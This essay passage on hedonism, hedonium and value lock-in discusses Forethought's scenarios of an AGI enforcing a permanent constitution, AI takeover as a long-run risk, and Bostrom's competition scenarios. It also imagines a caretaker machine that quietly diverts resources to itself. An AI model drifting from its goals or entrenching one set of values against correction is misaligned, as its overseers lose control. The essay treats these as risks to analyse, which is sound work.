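Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (who introduced the word hedonium), describes how lock-in narrows the possibilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) After lock-in, only a few of the many values that the powerful might have ended up with are still likely. Society could still change a great deal, but only within that range.

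*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises how this might work in a scenario where one country dominates the world and its leaders want to keep a constitution for ever.

1. Engineers build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give it the power to do so, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
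3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. They reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which go on learning, still have the same goal.

Human institutions have no equivalent of the last step. Forethought compares it to letting American judges ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's machines. A hedonist constitution might be very short, but its writers would face Hibbard's problem of defining pleasure well enough for a machine to follow.

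Other technologies would remove older limits on a ruler's influence. Stalin's values might have lasted much longer if he could have copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the government, police and army with the copies. People could also design their successors, since most new minds would probably be artificial. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of him. A zealot might even edit his own beliefs so that no evidence could shake his faith.

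Rulers have also lost power because of inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals. A civilisation that had already invented everything important would face no more surprises from technology, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, the balance of power might stop changing if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first claimed a star system might keep it indefinitely. The Sun probably gives out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

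Nobody would need all this technology at the start. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. After ten such steps, it would have been in power for more than 10,000 years. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A future full of hedonium might be especially stable. Hedonium would not need to know anything about the world, so it could not reconsider whether turning matter into hedonium had been a good idea. Only the machines that maintained it could reconsider, and their designers might have given them no reason to.

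### Objections to permanent lock-in

No empire or creed has yet managed to decide the long-run future, which is an obvious reason to doubt that hedonists could. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it does not establish that society behaves like a roulette wheel.

*The case for trying to make good futures better* discusses another objection, that people today may be wasting their time if they try to steer the distant future, just as cave dwellers would have been. But cave dwellers could not build machines to enforce their wishes or claim other star systems, so the comparison is persuasive only if those things will remain impossible for a long time.

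The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power which dominated Earth would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If he is right, nobody can lock in values for ever. This is little comfort to a pluralist, because one set of values could still prevail on Earth until then.

Deliberate lock-in also requires engineers to give a machine exactly the goal they intend. In a survey that the company AE Studio published on the EA Forum, researchers working on this problem generally did not think the field was on track to solve it. If the problem remains unsolved, a dictator's plan might fail, but the machine's accidental goals could become permanent instead.

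The timing is also very uncertain. In 2025, Forethought cited forecasts from the site Metaculus of a 77% chance that AGI, on one definition, would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100.

In its essay, Forethought estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, and Forethought does not claim that lock-in is certain, but the first premise requires only that lock-in be a serious possibility.

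### Who would be in the room

An intelligence explosion could concentrate power because self-improving machines might turn one country's small lead into an overwhelming one. Forethought therefore expects a single country or alliance to become much stronger than all the others, even if no individual takes over. That supports the second premise but makes the third less likely, because people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and few of them have been moral philosophers. Forethought fears a ruler who tortures enemies for entertainment. A universalist hedonist would find that at least as terrible as anyone else would.

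A small group might also gain this power without seeking it, for instance by being the first to build a superintelligent machine. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* discusses what such a group should do. It argues that an immediate, binding vote by all humanity on every aspect of the future would not realistically work. It predicts that people looking for the best answers will reinvent ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had decades ago. Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would work out what people would want if they knew more, which would give a hedonist programmer no more say than anyone else. However, a group with so much power might not keep to such a plan.

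### How many hedonists are there?

In 2019 the group Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists about their moral views. About 2,500 people gave valid responses, and 80.7% of effective altruists identified with consequentialism, the view that an action's results make it right or wrong. According to the report on the EA Forum, they favoured utilitarianism in particular. But respondents chose from four broad moral views, and the published results do not separate consequentialists who care only about pleasure from those who care about satisfied preferences or a longer list of goods. The results are therefore compatible with hedonists making up little more than a tenth of the movement, as they do among professional philosophers, or as much as four fifths, if every consequentialist in the survey was a hedonist.

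AE Studio surveyed people closer to AI development. Its sample had about 250 effective altruists and 125 researchers working to make AI follow human intentions, including at least one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey measured their moral outlook on scales for traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups gave tradition little weight, and the effective altruists valued compassion more than the researchers. These results cannot identify hedonists, because a hedonist and a pluralist could score the same on all three scales.

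AE Studio also found that effective altruists misjudged one another's views. They expected their colleagues to consider AI risk the most promising cause, but their colleagues preferred global health and animal welfare. Impressions of what people in the movement believe are therefore poor evidence about hedonism too. However, funding for different causes matched these mistaken impressions better than it matched members' own opinions. The views of a few wealthy donors or company directors may matter much more than the average member's.

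Prominent people's writings are a better guide to what individuals believe, but not to how many people are hedonists. Pearce, Singer and de Lazari-Radek are hedonists, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom are not. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* finds both theories appealing but leans towards satisfying the preferences that people would have under ideal conditions. Forethought's writers think that some hedonist ideas have merit, but are not at all confident in them.

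The third premise also covers machines, but today's developers train models on human preferences and written principles instead of giving them a formula for pleasure. A machine would probably become hedonist only if someone deliberately gave it that goal or if it reached the goal by its own reasoning, which Häggström considers possible but doubtful.

### Gebru and Torres's charge

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a group of related ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmism looks forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space, and rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays.) Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies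 to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They see the goal of filling space with enormous numbers of future people as utilitarian, and they argue that talk of benefiting all humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harming people now. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

The history gives them some support, because the same mailing lists, institutes and donors connected many of these movements.

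Others object to treating the movements as one. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued that the acronym makes quarrelling groups look like a conspiracy and overlooks their left-wing members. The groups disagree about what is good. The Extropians left happiness off their list of things to expand, and Yudkowsky ranked growth above pleasure. They also disagree about AI. Yudkowsky, whose ideas helped create interest in superintelligence, now campaigns against building it. Companies and governments also have reasons to want AGI that don't depend on utilitarianism, such as profit and military strength.

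A utilitarian can want vast numbers of future people without thinking that pleasure is all that matters in their lives. Gebru and Torres therefore give better evidence that a small intellectual circle influenced the field than that hedonism guides it. But if they are right, a small group could impose a harmful vision of the future even if all its members thought other things mattered besides pleasure.

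### How hedonism might spread

A small minority could become more powerful before anyone made the irreversible decisions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers several ways a moral view might gain power by then.

Hedonists could gain influence through patience, since people who care about the distant future as much as the present have more reason to save. Suppose hedonists own 1% of the world's wealth and invest nearly all of it, so that their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. After about 160 years, they would own half. But any other patient group could use the same strategy, and the decisions that shape the long-run future might be made long before then.

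Growing wealth might also favour hedonists. Someone who wants a comfortable life eventually has everything she can use, so a society millions of times richer than ours might spend most of its resources on goals that never run out, such as maximising pleasure. But selfish goals can be endless too. Forethought imagines people who want more and more blissful copies of themselves, or more and more shrines to their own image. A total hedonist would at least welcome the copies. Great wealth also doesn't seem to make people very generous at present. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

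Hedonists might also hope that superintelligent advisers could persuade everyone to accept hedonism, which they believe is true, by correcting mistakes of fact and logic. Forethought doubts this. If there is an objective moral truth, people may find it so alien that they refuse to act on it, or prefer not to learn it. If there isn't one, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same view, and slight differences between them can become large after much more reflection.

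Experience might persuade people of hedonism where argument could not. If pleasure reveals its own goodness, as Sinhababu argues, people who tried better and better experiences might become hedonists without meaning to. Forethought raises two doubts. People may not want to become machines for generating pleasure, even if it would be good for them. The best experiences may also require a mind so different that nobody could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

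Hedonists might not agree with one another. Two people who both accept classical utilitarianism still have to decide what pleasure is, which physical structures can feel it and which possible experience is best. If one favours vast, contemplative minds and the other favours butterflies, each may think the other's perfect universe wastes nearly everything. A takeover by hedonists would therefore require one faction to prevail over the rest.

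### An error that runs both ways

The fourth premise is about how much others would lose. The main theories of well-being mostly agree in ordinary life, but in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that a civilisation able to design minds from scratch would have to choose between those theories. The minds it designed might feel constant bliss without knowledge or friendship, or get everything they wanted while hardly enjoying it.

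They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and do not grow. An objective-list theorist might think this future has lost almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of striving, friendship and art might be just as wasteful, because its resources could have supported happiness machines instead. In the earlier example, hedonium produced 10,000 units of pleasure from the resources that gave one woman 10. On those figures, a universe of people like her would contain a thousandth of the pleasure that hedonium could produce from the same resources.

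Pluralists who fear a hedonist lock-in therefore cannot treat the future they prefer as the safe choice. If they lock it in and hedonism is true, the loss is as great as the one they feared. The inhabitants would probably not notice either mistake, because the happiness machines would be blissful and the people with friends and art would be contented.

Pluralists who simply add pleasure to other goods face a further problem. Suppose a woman's life contains 10 units of pleasure and 20 units of other goods, for a total of 30. The same resources would yield 10,000 units of pleasure as hedonium, which these pluralists must count as more than 300 times better. They can avoid that result by multiplying the goods instead, by limiting how much value pleasure alone can contribute, or by giving the other goods far more weight. Otherwise, their own view implies that a hedonist takeover would produce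 a better future than the one they were planning.

### Loving the gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how much a future is worth. A guaranteed future is worth half as much as the best future humanity could achieve if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

They apply the method to what they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. They are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like and at peace, and Earth is a natural paradise. Most people would consider this close to perfect. But humanity might reach 20 billion galaxies, and someone who thinks that value rises in proportion to the resources used will consider even a perfect Milky Way only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. She would rather take a 0.001% chance of a nearly best future, with extinction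 otherwise, than be certain of common-sense utopia.

This preference would be alarming in anyone who controlled a superintelligent machine, but it comes from adding up value without limit rather than from hedonism. A utilitarian who wanted to maximise satisfied desires would make the same choice, as would a pluralist who thought twice as many good lives were twice as good. A hedonist who cared about average pleasure could refuse the gamble.

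An upper limit on value does not always help. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to it, so each extra galaxy adds almost as much value as the one before. The limit helps only if it applies to humanity's own contribution, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views hard to defend.

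The gap between a good future and the best one may also be larger than people imagine, because experiences seem to vary enormously in intensity. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness it gave him. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Dostoevsky was exaggerating, and memory is a doubtful guide to intensity. But if stranger minds could feel much more than his did, a hedonist who pursued the wrong kind of pleasure could miss nearly as much value as a pluralist who didn't pursue pleasure at all.

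### Bargains between moral views

The options discussed so far give the whole universe to a single theory. People with different values might do better by dividing it, as in Bostrom's reserve for humanity. How much they gain depends on how much each side wants.

Suppose a hedonist values every galaxy equally, so 60% of the galaxies would give her 60% of what she wants. Her neighbour wants a civilisation of friends and artists, and 1% of the galaxies would satisfy him completely. If they fight and each has an even chance of taking everything, each can expect to achieve 50% of their goal on average. If they agree that he gets 1% of the galaxies and she gets the rest, she achieves 99% of her goal and he achieves all of his.

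Suppose that he also values every galaxy equally, but wants each one for art and friendship. Any galaxy he gets is a loss to her. An even split spares them the damage of a war and the risk of getting nothing, but it gives each of them only half the galaxies, the same as they could expect from fighting.

They could improve on this only if the same galaxy served both purposes. In Forethought's example, a hedonist and someone who values wisdom might both fill their galaxies with beings that are blissful and wise.

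| The hedonist's neighbour | Expected result of a fight | Best bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 1% of the galaxies | 50% each | Hedonist 99%, neighbour 100% |
| Wants every galaxy for another purpose | 50% each | 50% each |
| Wants every galaxy, and shared use gives each side 80% of its aim | 50% each | 80% each |

The last bargain works only if blissful, wise beings are nearly as good by each standard as the best specialised ones. If wisdom took so many resources that each galaxy produced only 5% as much bliss, the hedonist would do better with half the galaxies to herself. Forethought thinks the bargain is likely to fail in this way when both sides want as much as possible from every galaxy, because each view's best use of a galaxy is probably very specific.

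Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two believers who each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, but either might make a deal with an environmentalist. Similarly, two hedonists who disagree about the best experience might gain less from bargaining than a hedonist and a nature lover who wants only a few beautiful planets would.

Bargaining changes the worry, because if most people would be content with a small part of the universe, a hedonist minority might get nearly all the rest without taking anything that others wanted. Even a tiny group might manage this if it had something to offer in return. Pluralists would have a serious complaint only if they wanted the rest too, or cared about what happened there.

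### When the bargaining fails

Even a promising bargain can fail if someone threatens to make dolorium, the painful opposite of hedonium, unless a hedonist gives up her galaxies. Hedonists are especially easy to threaten because they care about suffering wherever it occurs. If a galaxy of suffering is ten times as bad as a galaxy of pleasure is good, carrying out the threat in one galaxy out of ten would outweigh the pleasure in the other nine. Negative utilitarians would have even more to lose. A law against threats might help, but Forethought is unsure whether everyone would agree to one or whether it would last.

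Majority rule is also risky for minorities. Voters who disliked happiness machines might ban them everywhere, even in galaxies that nobody else wanted to use. A hedonist who believes that such a ban would waste almost the whole universe has the same reason to fear lock-in as her opponents do. Protecting minority views would therefore help both sides, since neither knows who will be in the majority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends strengthening moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance for similar reasons.

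The terms of an agreement would also depend on when it was made. People who now want only health, comfort and time with their families might give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they were immensely rich and had satisfied those wishes, they might want galaxies as well, and the hedonist would have to offer much more. An early agreement would suit the hedonist, but the others might later regret it.

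All this assumes that each side has some power. A hedonist who already controlled everything would not need to bargain, but she might still concede something because she is unsure that hedonism is true. Suppose she is 90% sure of it and gives a 10% chance to the view that a civilisation of friends and artists on 1% of the galaxies achieves everything worth having. Score the best future on either view at 100 points. If she leaves them that 1%, she loses one point if hedonism is true, an expected loss of 0.9, and gains 100 points if the other view is true, an expected gain of 10. The expected gain is larger, so she should leave them the 1%.

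The calculation treats a perfect future as equally important on both theories, but she doesn't have to. If she thinks that a universe of hedonium would matter 20 times as much as the pluralist's best future, the expected loss rises to 18 and she should keep everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have no settled way to compare the stakes of different moral theories, and the choice of method can reverse the decision. Whether the pluralists get their one per cent could therefore depend on how their ruler makes that comparison.

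## Does hedonism defeat itself?

A hedonist ruler would be less alarming if hedonism tended to defeat itself, and critics have suggested several ways it might. People who aim at pleasure may get less of it. Blissful beings may forget to eat or fail to defend themselves. Rivals that don't care about pleasure may displace them. Hedonists may also use a galaxy's resources on machines that turn out to feel nothing. Solving one of these problems would still leave the others.

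### Aiming at pleasure and missing

Bishop Butler thought people could become so absorbed in their own interest that they damage it, because he believed pleasure comes from getting things we want other than pleasure. A hungry woman enjoys dinner because she wants food. If she wanted only enjoyment, dinner would not satisfy any desire she had. John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion after his depression. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote, "and you cease to be so." He thought people who watch their pleasures too closely begin to find fault with them.

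The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, called this the fundamental paradox of egoistic hedonism, but he did not think it was very serious. He described the pursuit of one's own pleasure as "practically self-limiting" because a person who wants the most pleasure must put it out of her mind for much of the time. People already do this when they play games. A woman who sits down to cards for fun soon cares about winning, and has more fun as a result. Sidgwick admitted that egoists cannot have one pleasure, the exaltation of giving oneself up completely for someone else, but he thought few people ever feel it.

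Psychologists have found some evidence for Mill's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* describes an experiment in which Schooler and colleagues played people a melody that was neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. They asked some listeners to try to feel as good as possible, and the effort backfired. Mauss and colleagues got a similar result with a happy film clip. But these experiments tested people who were trying to improve a feeling in the moment, so they are weak evidence about someone who chooses a career because she expects to enjoy it and then focuses on the work.

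People are also bad at predicting what will please them, so they choose jobs, holidays and partners that disappoint them. This gives them a reason to take advice or try things out first, but no reason to think that pleasure is worth less than they supposed.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well. He denied that such a theory fails on its own terms. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, but sleep is still good for her. Similarly, if concentrating on pleasure spoils it, a hedonist has a hedonist reason to concentrate on something else. Parfit thought it was more serious for a theory to be directly self-defeating, meaning that people who successfully followed it would do worse by its own standard. Hedonism as a theory of value cannot fail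 in this way, because it only ranks outcomes and contains no instructions.

In an extreme case, hedonists might produce the most pleasure by persuading everyone, themselves included, to stop believing in hedonism. The theory would then have no followers, but it could still be true.

### Can a rational hedonist enjoy anything?

In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) tries to turn the paradox into an objection to hedonism as a theory. His version does not depend on human weaknesses such as excessive self-scrutiny.

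1. A rational person who believes that something is not worth wanting for its own sake will not want it for its own sake.
2. A hedonist believes that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake. If she is rational, she therefore wants nothing else in that way.
3. Someone who wants only pleasure will get little of it, because pleasure depends on satisfying other desires.
4. Other things being equal, we should reject a theory of value if believing it would prevent rational people from getting what it counts as valuable.

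Dietz supports the first premise with the example of a medical student who says that surgery is the only specialty worth wanting, yet strongly wants to go into dermatology. Her thinking seems to have gone wrong. He bases the fourth premise on the hope that moral philosophy will help people live well.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt because it relies on Butler's account of pleasure, which many philosophers reject. A man who smells jasmine in the street may enjoy it without having wanted anything like it. Berridge's evidence that wanting and liking are partly separate in the brain also counts against defining one in terms of the other. If pleasure is simply a feeling, a rational hedonist can enjoy a hot bath like anyone else. The fourth premise is doubtful too, since the truth about value might be bad for the people who learn it. Dietz allows for this by including the words "other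 things being equal".

The argument also applies to hedonism's rivals. If only the satisfaction of desires is good, a rational person who believes this will want only that her desires be satisfied, and she will have no other desires to satisfy. A mixed theory, on which friendship is good for people only if they want it, has the same problem. Dietz thinks both theories are more vulnerable to the argument than hedonism is, because they involve desire by definition.

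He also thinks hedonists have a way out. They can say that the swim, rather than the enjoyment, is good for a swimmer, provided she enjoys it. She can then want to swim for its own sake. This would suit the descendants Pearce imagines, who would still swim. It is less useful to defenders of hedonium, who want bliss without supplying anything for it to be about.

### A machine that wants other people to enjoy themselves

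Most of these difficulties disappear when someone aims at another person's pleasure. A cook can think all evening about whether her guests are enjoying themselves without spoiling their dinner. A superintelligent machine trying to please people would be in a similar position. It would have no feelings, or none that mattered to the task, that it could disturb by monitoring them, and it could presumably predict people's reactions better than they can.

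The guests need desires of their own if Butler is right about pleasure. Dietz points out that this could be a problem for a group of unselfish hedonists. If two friends each want only the other to be happy, neither wants to eat pizza or go hiking, so neither can do anything to please the other. A machine could prevent this by leaving people's ordinary desires alone, or by designing minds that have plenty of them. It would only have to avoid converting everyone to its own outlook.

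A machine that learned from people's reports might still cause the problem Mill described. If it asked people every few minutes how happy they were, the questions might make them less happy. But a capable machine would detect this and ask less often.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that some machines already reason like hedonists. Programs trained by reinforcement learning choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward, and Roff compares this with hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each action by how much pleasure it produces. The arithmetic is similar, but a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, whereas each program counts only its own reward, which may not feel like anything. Such programs also show no sign of the paradox of hedonism, since a chess program does not play worse for having winning as its only goal.

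Several machines might interfere with one another, however. Roff describes a person who jumps a queue because she thinks her time is worth more than the next person's. If everyone did the same, there would be no queue. Similarly, machines that each served a different owner's pleasure could leave all the owners worse off, while one machine that served everybody would have a reason to keep rules such as queuing.

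The paradox of hedonism therefore offers little protection against a hedonist machine, because it mainly hinders people who pursue their own pleasure too anxiously, and critics were not worried about those people.

### Rats at the lever

A more practical worry is that beings who can have bliss at will may neglect everything else. The evidence usually comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak electric current. Rats with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and almost stopped when the experimenters turned off the current. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours.

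In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported an experiment in which hungry rats had one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats could get food at no other time. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, spent so much of the hour pressing the stimulation lever that they starved.

People who retell this result often leave out the time limit. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer let rats stimulate themselves day and night for weeks, with food and water always available, and the rats went on eating and sleeping. Together, the experiments suggest that artificial reward can override hunger when an animal has to choose quickly between them, but they do not show that every creature able to stimulate its own pleasure will do so until it dies.

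Humans may have more control, according to *Wireheading Done Right* by Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness (Gómez Emilsson, 2016). He claims that people with electrodes feel compelled to use them when they are suffering, but can leave the button alone when they already feel good. If so, the electrode would be less dangerous for someone whose ordinary life was delightful than for someone who was miserable. He cites no study for this claim, and he admits that some people do stimulate themselves continuously.

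Pearce's gradients of bliss would avoid the problem, since his descendants would still have reasons to look after themselves. In an essay on Qualia Computing, he also suggests that happy beings would be safer than we are. He imagines that instructions for making a deadly, highly infectious germ become public. Only total surveillance could then stop a misanthrope or idealist from using them, and it would probably fail. He says that people who were happy by nature would be unable even to imagine such a weapon. This is plausible for killers who act from despair, but less so for idealists, who might carry out their plans happily. People who cannot imagine an attack would also be badly placed to prevent one.

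Someone who prefers uniform bliss can leave repair and defense to machines that feel nothing. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources. Minds that look after themselves produce 20 units of pleasure from each unit of resources, for a total of 2,000. Hedonium produces 50 from each unit, but some resources must go to the machines. If the machines take 20 units, the other 80 produce 4,000 units of pleasure. A total hedonist would prefer hedonium as long as the machines take fewer than 60 units.

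A caretaker would meet the objection from the rats, but the outcome would then depend on the caretaker's goals. If it slowly began to use more resources for itself, the hedonium would not notice. Its designers would therefore have to get its goals right and keep them from changing, which is the same technical problem as value lock-in.

### Minds with no time for fun

Even a well-maintained society might lose to competitors that devote no resources to pleasure. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could happen after people learn to copy their minds into computers.

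In one scenario, the copies start to buy mental skills. A copy with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module and forgets how to add. It then hires a language module to express its thoughts, and an executive module to decide what to do with its life. Copies that do these things for themselves may enjoy it, but they are less productive, and over time the others replace them. Eventually the economy consists of specialised modules trading with one another. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, because it might be far richer and more complicated than ours but have nobody in it who is conscious.

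In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no time for anything but work. Humour, love, sport and conversation helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least did not stop them. They might not help a digital worker whose job is to make tiny improvements to some measure of output.

Bostrom explains that prosperity would not protect them, because copies could multiply faster than the economy grows. People today are rich because economies have long grown faster than populations, but copies could multiply in days. If their number doubled every week and the economy doubled every four weeks, after eight weeks there would be 256 times as many copies and only four times as much wealth. Average income would fall to a sixty-fourth of its starting level, and those who spent any of it on leisure would find it hardest to survive.

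One hopeful reply is that play and art might persist as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail impresses peahens because a weak bird could not grow and carry one, and a poem may work the same way. Bostrom doubts that digital minds would need such displays, because they might not reproduce sexually, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more than from a poem. Such displays are also not always worth having. Some chiefs on the north-west coast of America, for example, destroyed great quantities of property to prove that they could afford to.

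He also distinguishes two kinds of defeat. The minds that enjoy life might die out, or they might survive in comfort while others took a growing share of the universe. A total hedonist would regard even the second outcome as a disaster, because of the pleasure that the resources taken by others could have produced. A pluralist who wanted only one flourishing civilisation might hardly mind.

### One power to change the rules

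The first of two remedies Bostrom considers is to prevent minds without enjoyment from arising. He thinks this would fail, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it made them more successful. A ban strict enough to stop every such change would also require a society where nobody could experiment.

He prefers to change which kinds of mind succeed, by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that enjoy life. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and efficient minds without pleasure increase theirs by 10% a year while minds with pleasure increase theirs by 8%. The efficient minds would be about six times as rich after a century and nearly 10,000 times as rich after five centuries. A tax that cut their growth to 8% would keep the groups equal while still letting everyone use unfeeling machines where they did the most good.

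But a country that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single power at the highest level of decision-making, could sustain the policy. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. It could leave most of life unregulated, provided that it had no outside rival and no internal one could overthrow it.

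He admits that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Someone would have to decide which minds deserved the subsidy, and a hedonist might choose minds that felt bliss and did nothing else. Stopping runaway competition this way thus requires the same concentration of power that made a hedonist minority seem dangerous.

Bostrom argues that past progress does not guarantee that either scenario will be avoided, since evolution does not select for what people value. He does not claim that either is likely. The scenarios are as much a problem for people who value friendship and art as for hedonists, because competition that removed pleasure would remove those too. Yudkowsky's civilisation would therefore need the same protection as Pearce's.

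### Selling new kinds of bliss

Gómez Emilsson wants to delay a singleton for as long as possible, so he looks for a way happy minds could win the competition. Their opponents are "pure replicators", which he defines as intelligences that do not care how their own or anyone else's experiences feel. Pure replicators put everything into surviving and multiplying. He thinks the most dangerous might be people who have given up every other interest to compete.

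Engineered pleasure could help against them, he argues, if it made people better at something others would pay for, but present methods make people worse at such work. He divides pleasure into fast euphoria, which comes from stimulants, exercise and anticipation; slow euphoria, which comes from opioids, massage and hugs; and spiritual pleasure, which comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs. Each use of a stimulant or an opioid weakens the effect of the next, and withdrawal produces the opposite feeling. Even without those effects, fast euphoria would be a problem because it reinforces whatever a person happens to be doing, so someone on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours. She can also barely think beyond the next few hours, so she may find it hard to save for retirement.

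He proposes rotating the three kinds of euphoria. Engineers would alter the brain so that each kind temporarily dulled its own effect and made a different kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, always feel good but never want to stay in the same state. They are full of energy in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night.

He analysed how moods followed one another in reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from a list of 176 emotions. "Hopeful" and "relieved" often came between depressed moods and good ones, while people who felt "blessed" or "loved" tended to stay in a good mood for longer than he expected. This supports the idea that people move between emotions along regular paths, but it does not show that anyone could build a closed loop of pleasant ones. He expects the research to cost billions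 of dollars.

Leona and Link would earn their living by discovering new pleasant states of consciousness and selling instructions for reaching them. Groups of such explorers might become rich, since making people happier is already an enormous industry. Gómez Emilsson borrows three tests from evolutionary game theory: a lasting strategy must do well against strong rivals, do well among its own kind, and resist opponents designed to exploit it. He thinks explorers who share discoveries would do well among themselves, and that their knowledge of minds would make them hard to trick.

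He recognises that the first test is the plan's weak point. Explorers can make money only while enough customers care how they feel. Pure replicators have no use for a new kind of bliss, so the explorers' income would shrink as replicators spread, which is when the explorers would need it most. The plan might stop a society of pleasure-seekers from turning into replicators, but it would help much less once that change had begun.

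### Which machines feel anything?

Even if the hedonists win, they still have to know what to build. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the EA Forum, starts with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Making one satisfies its reward function, so on a crude definition the machine is happy. Few people would think a universe of paperclips wonderful for that reason. The post's simpler example is an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Flipping a trillion such switches to "pleasure" would presumably do nobody any good.

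Many hedonists would agree, because they value feelings and not labels. But a strange mind's feelings are hard to check. Nobody could trust its answers to questions about its experience, and it might have no brain chemicals like ours to measure. The post favors valuing other creatures' experiences to the extent that they resemble human ones, and avoiding the creation of beings very unlike us. It also raises the fear that competition would make such beings less and less like humans and more like the paperclip machine.

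She sees some unpleasant consequences. If consciousness means similarity to one's own mind, an American should think that people in distant countries are slightly less conscious than her neighbours. One commenter imagines aliens who know the pain of cuts and blows but have never felt a burn. They would work hard to prevent stabbings but see no reason to save anyone from a fire.

The aliens' mistake suggests that we can use similarity more narrowly, to judge whether a creature has feelings. A brain like ours is good evidence that it does, but it does not follow that unfamiliar feelings matter less once we know they exist. A hedonist can therefore be confident that people have feelings, fairly confident that rats do, and very unsure about a new kind of computer, without valuing any pleasure the computer had less than her own.

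### The symmetry theory of valence

A hedonist could settle the matter if she had a formula for valence. Michael Johnson, who co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, proposed one in *Principia Qualia* in 2016. He assumed that every conscious experience can be described exactly by a mathematical object. According to his symmetry theory of valence, the more symmetrical that object is, the more pleasant the experience. An object is symmetrical if some change leaves it the same, as turning a square by 90 degrees does.

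The theory is attractive because it applies to any physical system, including ones with no nerves or brain chemicals. Gómez Emilsson hoped in the same year for an equation for calculating how good a system felt from its physical description. He later suggested testing the theory by breaking large-scale brain activity down into waves, rather like the notes in a chord, and predicted that people would feel better when these waves were in harmony.

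Some of the theory's appeal comes from music and meditation. Notes whose frequencies form a simple ratio, such as 3 to 2, sound pleasant together to most Western listeners, and their combined wave repeats regularly. Experienced meditators describe some of their most blissful states as smooth and uniform. But musical taste depends partly on culture. In 2016 Josh McDermott and colleagues reported that the Tsimane', an Amazonian people with little exposure to Western music, found dissonant chords as pleasant as harmonious ones.

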